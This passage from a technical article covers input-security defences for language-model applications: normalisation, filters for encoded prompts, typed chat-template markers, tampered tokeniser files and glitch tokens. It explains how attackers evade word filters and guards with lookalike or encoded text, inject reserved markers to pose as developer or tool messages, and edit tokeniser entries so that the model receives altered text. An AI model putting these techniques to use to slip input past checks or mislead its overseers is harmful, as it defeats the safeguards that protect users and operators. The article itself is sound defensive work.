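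The lookalike table and NFKC convert 31 characters differently, by paultendo's count. One is ſ, the long *s* of old books, which NFKC turns into *s* and the table turns into *f*. The word "ſlow" therefore becomes "slow" or "flow", depending on which conversion comes first. NFKC gives the right reading here, so it makes sense to apply it before the table when preparing text for comparison.

A skeleton is only for comparing strings. The consortium likens it to a hash, a short code that programs use to compare data, and says it isn't meant for display. Sending skeletons to the model would turn every *modem* into *rnodern* and much Russian text into nonsense. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so an application that stores them has to recompute them after an update.

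### Invisible characters

NFC and NFKC leave most invisible characters in place, including soft hyphens and the zero-width characters that control how letters join. Removing them repairs words copied from web pages. But some writing systems need invisible characters, so deleting all of them changes what people wrote.

| Text | What the invisible character does | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persian for "a letter" | keeps two letters from joining | the word means "names" |
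| Malayalam for "eyewitness" | keeps two consonants from combining | the spelling is wrong |
| Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" | joins letters into one shape | *Sri* has an unacceptable form |
| the emoji for a female technologist | joins a woman and a laptop | two separate emoji |
| the flag of Scotland | a series of invisible tags names the country | a plain black flag |

The three language examples come from the consortium's security standard, which recommends allowing joining characters only where they are needed. In scripts like Arabic, a non-joiner belongs between letters that would otherwise connect. In many Indic scripts, both kinds of joining character can follow a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. These rules are for identifiers, so a chat application also has to allow the sequences used in emoji.

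The rules still allow some characters that make no visible difference. In Tamil, for example, only one case needs a joining character, but the general rules allow it in many others. An application with Tamil users could keep the character in that one case and remove it everywhere else in Tamil text. Joining characters are rare, so the extra checks take hardly any time.

A copy of the text with invisible characters removed is good enough for the word filter to check. If removing them turns "a letter" into "names", this does no harm unless one of those words is on the filter's list, because neither the reader nor the model receives the copy.

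### The same string for the filter and the model

Normalisation protects an application only if the filter and the model receive the same normalised string. There are two ways to get this wrong.

If a filter runs before normalisation, later software can turn the text into a word the filter would have blocked. For example, *lowest* in full-width letters passes the shop's filter. A SentencePiece tokeniser with default settings then applies NFKC normalisation, and the model receives the ordinary word. This conversion is built into the tokeniser, so it happens without any separate code in the application.

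If a filter checks a cleaned copy of the text but the model gets the original, the model can receive characters that were never checked. For example, if the filter deletes invisible characters only from its own copy, they still become tokens in the model's input. The safe rule is to either delete a character from the model's text too or check it.

Guard classifiers can cause the same mismatch. If a message contains "10⁹", a guard whose tokeniser applies NFKC receives "109", while a Llama model receives "10⁹" because its tokeniser class does no normalisation. This example is harmless, but the guard and the model process different text. Applying the same normalisation form to the text before it reaches either tokeniser removes most such differences.

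Comparison copies are still a useful addition. The application can search the NFKC version and the skeleton for listed words and, if it finds none, send the model the normalised original. It should make skeletons of the listed words too, because otherwise *modem* on the list would never match its skeleton, *rnodern*, in the copy.

Joining strings can undo normalisation. If one field ends in *e* and the next begins with a combining acute accent, each is in NFC by itself, but together they contain an é in its two-part form. Words can also form across a join, as when one field ends in *low* and the next begins with *est*. The application should therefore join the fields before normalising and checking the text. Splitting a normalised document into segments for the guard is safe in this respect, because every part of a normalised string is itself normalised.

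### Characters per token as a filter

Normalisation can't help with a message in Base64 or a simple cipher, because the characters are already ordinary. A word filter finds no listed words in it, and a guard trained on normal language may not understand it, though a large model often can. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter to detect such text, which divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

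Encoded text breaks into short pieces, as the scrambled *tolsew* did. In an example from the paper, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. With each letter moved three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: with that letter shift, with digits in place of similar-looking letters, backwards, in binary and in Base64. Including the originals, this gave them about 120,000 prompts. They ran four tokenisers on these prompts and chose the best threshold for each tokeniser.

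| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy, by encoding | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4–99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4–99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7–99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1–99.4% | 1.2% |

The paper doesn't report the figures in the last column, but its accuracy results suggest them. For each tokeniser, four of the five encodings have the same accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the filter's only errors in those tests were flagging the same ordinary prompts each time. Ordinary prompts make up half of each test, so 99.6% accuracy means the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

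The filter also compares well with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity from three small models didn't clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones, and it requires running a model. Counting characters per token requires only a tokeniser, which many applications already run to enforce token limits.

A filter that averages characters per token over a whole prompt can miss a short encoded passage in a long prompt. If 2,000 characters of English average 4.5 characters per token and 200 encoded characters average 2, the whole prompt averages 4.0, well above every threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window, which applies the same test to a few tokens at a time. They found that the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens, and their example window is five tokens long.

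Such a short window will cause many false alarms on real messages. Qwen3.8 puts every digit in its own token, so five tokens from the middle of a phone number average 1 character per token. A 1,000-token prompt contains 996 windows of this length, and any one of them can trigger the filter. Zychlinski and Kainan give one example of the method but no false-alarm rate. A 50-token window containing an 11-digit phone number among ordinary words averages about 3.7 characters per token and passes, but a window containing a 20-token encoded passage also passes.

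### Other scripts, code and keys

Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token even when nobody has encoded anything, so the basic filter confuses them with encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokeniser, which has few merges for other scripts. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the results and divide by the length of the text:

ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens ÷ length of the text.

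For English, the ratio of decoded symbols to characters is exactly 1. The Chinese text 你好吗 has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens. Many of these tokens hold only part of a character, but each decodes to at least one symbol, often a placeholder. That gives at least six symbols for three characters, a ratio of at least 2. The application can use a ratio above 1 to detect that the text is in another script and that the normal threshold doesn't apply.

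This fix leaves some gaps. An emoji can also raise the ratio above 1, so an application should exempt only the passage in the other script and still test the rest of the message. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic because they lacked evidence that such attacks work.

Languages written in the Latin alphabet could be a bigger problem. In Silfverström's data, Finnish texts were 6% longer than the English ones and took twice as many tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the English texts average 4.5 characters per token, the Finnish ones average about 2.4, which is below all four thresholds. The GPT-2 check probably wouldn't exempt Finnish, because GPT-2 has single tokens for common accented letters such as ä and ö. The main test used only English prompts, so its results don't measure accuracy for Finnish users.

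Playcode's samples give some idea of how the filter would handle code. With OpenAI's tokeniser, all five code samples have at least 3.3 characters per token, above GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92. With Claude's newer tokeniser, they have between 2.2 and 2.5, so any of the four published thresholds would flag them all. English prose has only 3.3 characters per token with that tokeniser, which leaves little room for a threshold that separates prose from encoded text and also accepts code.

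An application can run this filter with one fixed public tokeniser instead of the main model's, so that changing the model doesn't change the filter's results. No choice of tokeniser will help much with the access keys, file fingerprints and Base64 attachments that a coding assistant receives all day, because they resemble encoded prompts in the property that the filter measures.

Zychlinski and Kainan also appear to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds, which usually makes accuracy look too high. The effect is probably small with a single threshold and so many prompts, and the difference between their prompts and an application's real traffic is likely to matter much more.

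### False alarms in a million prompts

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong about most of the prompts it flags if the prompts it looks for are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is encoded, and the filter detects 99.8% of those and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. A million prompts include 100 encoded ones, and the filter catches nearly all of them. It also wrongly flags about 2,000 of the other 999,900, so only about one flag in 21 is correct.

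In general,

share of flags that are correct = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of prompts that are encoded, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table gives results for a million prompts. It includes Prompt Guard 2 at Meta's published setting, on the assumption that attacks are equally rare.

| Filter | Share of prompts it should catch | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
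|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per token, assumed rates | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Characters per token, estimate for GPT-4o | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 100 | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Characters per token, assumed rates | 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 9,980 | 1,980 | 83% |

The last row has the same filter as the first, but encoded prompts are a hundred times as common. The share of malicious prompts differs between applications, according to *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's card for the first version of the guard. A public chatbot that people test for fun might be close to the last row, while an internal tool for accountants is probably nearer the first.

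At the assumed rates, a reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged prompt needs 35 hours per million prompts. Blocking every flagged prompt takes no staff time but turns away about 2,000 innocent users, mostly people who paste code, send reference numbers or write in languages that the tokeniser covers poorly.

Blocking only the prompts that both filters flag would reduce false alarms, but it would probably miss many harmful prompts. The characters-per-token filter exists because guards often fail to interpret encoded text, so the guard may well pass the prompts that the other filter catches.

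A better use of a flag is to decide how to handle the prompt. If the flagged passage is valid Base64, the application can decode it and run the word filter and the guard on the result. If the passage matches the format of an order number, the application can ignore the flag. It can send the remaining cases to a larger, slower guard, or answer them without letting the model use tools. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a check that costs a cent adds about $21 per million prompts.

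### An order for the checks

The checks depend on each other, so their order matters. Limits that are quick to check come first because they protect the slower steps, and normalisation has to come before any step that compares or counts text.

1. Reject any request that exceeds the byte cap.
2. Accept only text. If the interface has to accept token numbers, decode them and encode the text again, so that the model receives the canonical tokenisation.
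3. Put the user's message, documents and tool results together in the order in which the model will receive them.
4. Apply NFC, or NFKC if the model's own tokeniser applies it. Remove invisible characters except where a language or an emoji needs them.
5. Check the length in bytes again. NFKC turns one Arabic character, ﷺ, into 18 characters, which take 33 bytes instead of 3.
6. Store the result, and let no later step change it.
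7. Run the word filter on the stored text and on its comparison copies.
8. Count the tokens with the model's tokeniser, enforce the token cap and calculate characters per token.
9. Run the guard on overlapping segments, with extra checks for anything that step 8 flagged.
10. Send the stored text to the model.

An agent has to repeat these steps whenever a tool returns new text, because that text becomes part of the next input. The model's answer also needs normalisation, the word filter and perhaps a guard before it reaches the user or another program.

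To confirm that nothing changes the text between steps 6 and 10, the application can hash both the stored text and the text it sends, and raise an alert if the hashes differ. This catches a library that trims spaces or a template that rewrites quotation marks. It can't detect normalisation inside the provider's tokeniser, so for a hosted model the developer has to rely on the documentation or send a few full-width letters and compare the token counts.

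A trial run without blocking, as for a new word list, should cover every language that the application supports and count the flags for each language separately. An overall rate could hide a problem in one language. If 99% of messages are in English and 1% are in Finnish, a filter that flags 0.5% of the English messages and 60% of the Finnish ones flags only 1.1% of all messages.

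## Reserved tokens and altered tokeniser files

Comparing hashes confirms that the text sent to the model is the text the application checked, but not that the tokeniser turns it into the right tokens. A tokeniser can convert part of a user's input into a control mark, and an altered tokeniser file can pair words with the wrong numbers.

### How a chat becomes one sequence

A chat application stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person and assistant for the model. The model only continues a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template, a text pattern that comes with the model, joins the messages into that sequence and adds reserved tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends.

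The toy vocabulary's fourteen tokens can have the numbers 0 to 13, with the ten letters first, then *es* (10), *est* (11), *lo* (12) and *low* (13). Suppose it also has four reserved tokens. Numbers 14, 15 and 16 open a system, user and assistant turn, and 17 ends a turn. If the developer's instruction is *newest* and the user writes *lowest*, the model receives

14, 5, 3, 2, 11, 17, 15, 13, 11, 17, 16.

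The 13 and 11 near the end are the user's word. The final 16 opens the assistant's turn, so what the model writes next is its answer. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

Even closely related models can use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are both based on Mistral-7B, but each has its own template, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse. Duplicate markers also do harm. If an application fills in the template and then tokenises the result separately, the tokeniser may add a start marker that the template has already written. Doing both in one call avoids this.

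### When a user types a marker

Templates usually write the markers as text, and the tokeniser replaces each marker's spelling with its reserved number wherever it appears. If a user's message contains the spelling of marker 17, the model receives a 17 in the middle of the message, and the rest appears to be outside the user's turn. This can happen by accident when someone pastes a page about chat templates into a chatbot. Someone who does it deliberately can make their own text look like a message from the developer or the result of a tool.

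*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of special-token attacks to SQL injection, which exploits a classic fault in database software. A poorly written program builds a query by pasting a customer's name between two apostrophes. If the name is O'Brien, its apostrophe ends the name after *O*, and the database tries to process *Brien* as part of the command. Well-written programs send the command and the name separately, so nothing in the name can be treated as part of the command.

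*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) and *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) report that models often give an instruction more authority when it follows a real reserved token than when it follows the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens, though text that only resembles a marker can also mislead models.

### Keeping typed markers as text

The remedy, as with databases, is to handle untrusted text separately from control markers. The application encodes the text with reserved tokens disabled and adds the markers by their token numbers. In Phi-3-mini's tokeniser, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is the single token 32001. Willison shows that the same characters become six ordinary tokens when reserved tokens are disabled.

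Libraries differ in how they handle reserved tokens by default. OpenAI's tiktoken raises an error if a text contains the spelling of a reserved token, according to the source code in Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*. This is safe, but an application that doesn't handle the error will fail on a harmless message that contains such a spelling. The function encode_ordinary avoids the error by treating all text as ordinary. Code published by PyTorch, a machine-learning library, encodes text this way and then adds the start and end markers by their token numbers.

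Hugging Face's Transformers library converts typed markers into reserved tokens unless the developer turns on the split_special_tokens setting, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. The library's function for filling in chat templates doesn't solve the problem, though Willison had hoped it would. Yang and colleagues found that all 256 popular chat tokenisers they tested turned typed markers into reserved tokens, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

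Turning on the setting still left 56.6% of the tokenisers vulnerable. It applies only to tokens the model's publisher labelled as special, and many publishers don't label the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The setting was enough for all 16 tokenisers from Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not for 85% of Qwen's. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in tokenisers used by 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models. An agent reads web pages and files as tool results, so the setting often misses the markers around its least trustworthy input.

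Yang and colleagues close the gap in four steps:

1. Copy the tokeniser and empty the table that links marker spellings to reserved numbers.
2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders instead of messages.
3. Replace the markers that the template wrote with their numbers.
4. Put the messages back and encode all the remaining text with the copy.

The copy of the tokeniser can't produce a reserved token from any text, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden spellings. For prompts without typed markers, its output was identical to normal tokenisation on all five models tested.

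Deleting typed markers is simpler, but it damages messages that are about markers, such as a developer's question about a chat log. Yang and colleagues asked the five models to copy such text, name the first marker, count the markers or redact them.

| Treatment of typed markers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Encode as reserved tokens (the usual default) | 8.5% |
| Delete | 2.2% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0% |
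| Replace with full-width lookalikes | 24.1% |
| Encode as ordinary text | 59.9% |

Another weakness of full-width lookalikes is that a later NFKC step would turn them back into the original characters. Many template engines escape HTML automatically, but this covers the characters that matter to a browser, which aren't necessarily the ones in a chat template. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests whether this escaping helps, as web developers may expect.

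With a hosted model, the provider's software handles the markers. A developer can get a rough idea of how it does this by counting the tokens in a typed marker. In a forum thread, *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?*, a user found that a chat marker took up six tokens in one of OpenAI's older models, which suggests it was treated as ordinary text, while the end-of-text marker took up one.

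### What an edited file can do

A downloaded model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers it computes with. The tokeniser comes in a few much smaller files that contain the vocabulary, merges, normalisation rules and reserved tokens. The chat template is also part of the tokeniser, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. Natanzi and Tang list tokeniser manipulation, malicious model files and compromised packages among the risks of the software supply chain.

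The model's weights fix what each token number means, but the tokeniser file sets which text goes with which number. *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a 2024 publication by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, showed that changing this pairing can alter the input a model receives or the output its users see. Common software for loading tokenisers didn't check that every piece of text had its own number.

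Suppose the shop's tokeniser also has a token *high*, with the number 18. The table shows three possible edits to the file.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| *low* gets the number 18 as well | a customer writes *lowest*, and the model receives *highest* |
| the text of 13 becomes *second-low* | the model writes *lowest*, and the customer reads *second-lowest* |
| *low* and *high* swap numbers | both directions change |

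The swap is the hardest of the three to notice because decoding partly undoes it. If a customer asks the model to repeat *lowest*, the reply is *lowest*. But if the customer asks for the lowest of $5 and $9, the model receives a question about the highest. It answers "The highest is $9", which the customer sees as "The lowest is $9".

In *Tokenizer Tampering* (May 2026), Divyanshu reported similar tests for the security company HiddenLayer. Changing the text of one vocabulary entry altered both a model's answers and the commands that an agent passed to its tools. The edit worked in three common model formats, SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from an altered model inherit the edit. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) adds that a planted entry can spread when developers move a tokeniser from one model to another.

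To make such an edit, an attacker needs write access to the public repository, to a copy on the company's own machines or to the process that builds its software. The attacker could often do other damage with that access, but a small change to a text file attracts less attention than new code.

### Why scans and text logs miss it

Editing a vocabulary entry doesn't change the model's weights, so a scan of the weights finds nothing. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the SafeTensors format and the scanners on public model sites guard against code that runs while a model loads, not against how the model behaves afterwards. The edited entry is plain data, so it passes these checks. Benchmark scores probably won't reveal the edit either if it affects only one word.

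Text logs record the input before encoding and the output after decoding, so they omit the step where the change happens. After the first edit in the table, the log contains a customer's question about the lowest price and an answer about the highest, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. After the second, the log contains *second-lowest*, as if the model had produced that word.

Zhan and colleagues point out that a reserved token looks identical in a log to the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens, so an investigator who has only the text can't tell which of them the model received.

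### The wrong version

Most tokeniser mismatches are probably accidental, such as when an engineer copies the files from another project or a program downloads the "latest" version when it restarts. A completely different tokeniser is easy to notice because its token IDs stand for different tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the answers become nonsense. Smaller differences are more troublesome because they are harder to notice. If the vocabulary is right but some merges are missing, the model receives noncanonical tokens, which it can usually still interpret.

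In *When Tokenizers Drift*, Verma and Zhang measured the effect of such a change for the security company Trend Micro in October 2025. They altered the merges for five small, old models such as GPT-2 and left the weights alone. The number of tokens per character rose from 0.32 to between 0.64 and 0.73, so the same text took 2 to 2.3 times as many tokens. The slowest 5% of tokenisation requests took at least 8% to 40% longer, depending on the model.

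With GPT-2's altered tokeniser, a 4,000-token window would hold about 5,900 characters of English instead of 12,500. At $8 per million tokens, a thousand requests of 1,500 characters would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85.

Verma and Zhang also compared languages, but those figures are doubtful. They report only 0.46 tokens per Chinese character for GPT-2, which uses six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗. They also write that Hindi rose by a larger percentage than English, but in their figures Hindi rose by 75% and English by 112%.

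The effect of a mismatch depends on where the tokeniser runs. A company that hosts its own model uses more computing time to process the extra tokens. If another company hosts the model, a wrong local copy makes the application's estimates and limits wrong but doesn't change the bill. Vendors also change tokenisers on purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, and a local copy that was right for the old model is then wrong for the new one.

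An outdated chat template or normaliser can change behaviour without changing the token count much. Verma and Zhang showed that an altered normaliser can turn a harmless reply into text that an agent's software treats as a command. They also blame the software, which acted on the text's format without checking its source.

### Glitch tokens

Even an unaltered tokeniser file can contain entries that the model handles badly. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first and rare in the second gets its own token, but the model has few chances to learn what that token means. These entries are called glitch tokens.

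In early examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Distribute" when users asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked what it knew about "TheNitrome", it described curry, but when they added a space after "The", it correctly identified Nitrome as a game studio.

Current models still have a milder form of the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The table gives the share of entries that each model got wrong, for five of the ten.

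| Model | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 19.5% |

The last column overstates the problem, since a model can understand a word and still miscount its letters. Even the repetition figures probably include fragments of characters, which are hard to repeat for other reasons. These figures are also shares of the vocabulary rather than of the text people write, and entries that were rare in training are usually rare in messages too. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary but different failure rates, so the tokeniser file isn't the only cause.

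Affected entries matter to an application when they appear in its own product names, database fields or code. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which a model mistook for a fort-building game. Five models averaged 45.2% on tasks built around affected entries, such as copying them or answering questions about them.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can break other words. In the toy tokeniser, removing the merge for *lo* would also stop *low* from forming. GlitchPatch leaves the tokeniser unchanged and replaces each troublesome token number with a sequence of better-known tokens that decodes to the same text. This fixed 85% of the failing entries on average, raised accuracy on the tasks from 45.2% to 67.8% and added less than 0.1% to the average response time. The replacement list works only for one version of one model, and rebuilding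 it took up to about two hours on eight data-centre processors.

Not every odd reply comes from a glitch token. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a report about Claude Opus 5, but the text in it is an ordinary unfinished phrase, "see the below". The report's writer suspects that the model continues the phrase as if it were an incomplete prompt.

### Checking the tokeniser

The basic protection is to pin the tokeniser by naming an exact version instead of accepting the latest. Pinning prevents unexpected updates, but a hash is needed to detect changes to the local copy, since changing even one character of a file changes its hash. A Go-language version of OpenAI's tokeniser, listed on pkg.go.dev, publishes the hash of the vocabulary file it was built from. Developers should hash every tokeniser file, including the chat template if it is stored separately.

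Verma and Zhang recommend comparing the hashes both before a release and whenever the model loads, and NVIDIA gives the same advice. The check at load time matters because a file can change after the release, or a changed setting can point the program to a different copy.

Hashes cover only the files, but a new version of the tokeniser library can split text differently with the same files. The running service should therefore also encode a fixed set of test strings and compare the results with stored token numbers. Another common test encodes a text, decodes it and checks that the result matches the original. The table compares these checks with an alert on tokens per character. It assumes that *lowest* is one of the test strings and that the stored token numbers come from a trusted copy.

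| Fault | File hash | Expected token numbers | Encode and decode | Tokens per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *low* has the number of *high* | catches | catches | catches if 18 decodes as *high* | misses |
| 13 decodes as *second-low* | catches | catches | misses | misses |
| *low* and *high* swap numbers | catches | catches | misses | misses |
| many merges are missing | catches | catches | misses | catches |
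| a new library splits text differently | misses | catches | misses | catches large changes |
| a glitch token | misses | misses | misses | misses |

Encoding text and decoding it again is a poor test for altered files because it only checks that decoding reverses encoding. After the second edit, *low* no longer has an entry, so *lowest* becomes *lo*, *w* and *est*, which still decode to *lowest*. The test is useful for finding lost accents, changed spaces and other damage from normalisation. When it starts from token numbers, it should compare bytes, because tiktoken's normal decoding replaces incomplete characters with placeholders.

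A hundred test strings of 30 tokens each include at most 3,000 different entries, about 2% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so they would probably miss an edit to a single entry. To avoid this, the service can decode every number in the vocabulary when it starts and compare the results with a stored list. That takes only 128,000 lookups and would catch all three edits to *low*, assuming that 18 decodes as *low* after the first edit.

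The test strings can then cover merges, normalisation and the template, which the list can't. A good set includes text in every supported language, long numbers, emoji, both ways of storing é and a typed marker. The typed marker should produce only ordinary tokens. The set should also include a complete conversation, to test the template and the order of the reserved tokens.

These comparisons can't detect a change made before the developer first hashed the file, because the hash and the expected numbers will match the altered version. A digital signature from the publisher helps if it covers the whole package and not only the weights, but it can't reveal an edit made before signing. Comparing the file with a copy from an independent source, or with the file from a related model that uses the same tokeniser, offers some protection. None of these checks would detect FragToken, which changes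 the model but not the tokeniser file.

Verma and Zhang suggest an alert when tokens per character change by more than 10% to 15% on a fixed set of sentences. On live traffic, the alert needs a separate baseline for each language. The only practical test for glitch tokens uses the model itself. A developer can ask it to repeat and describe each of the application's product names and important identifiers, and do so again whenever the model changes.

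Logging token numbers lets an investigator find out what the model received, though it doesn't prevent attacks. If the text log has *lowest* and the token log has 18 and 11, decoding the numbers with a trusted copy of the tokeniser gives *highest* and exposes the edit to the tokeniser file. The token log also shows whether a marker arrived as a reserved token. The tokens of an English text take about as much space as the text itself if they are stored as four-byte numbers. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn them back into words, so they need the same privacy protection as the text. Customers of hosted models usually have no token numbers to log.
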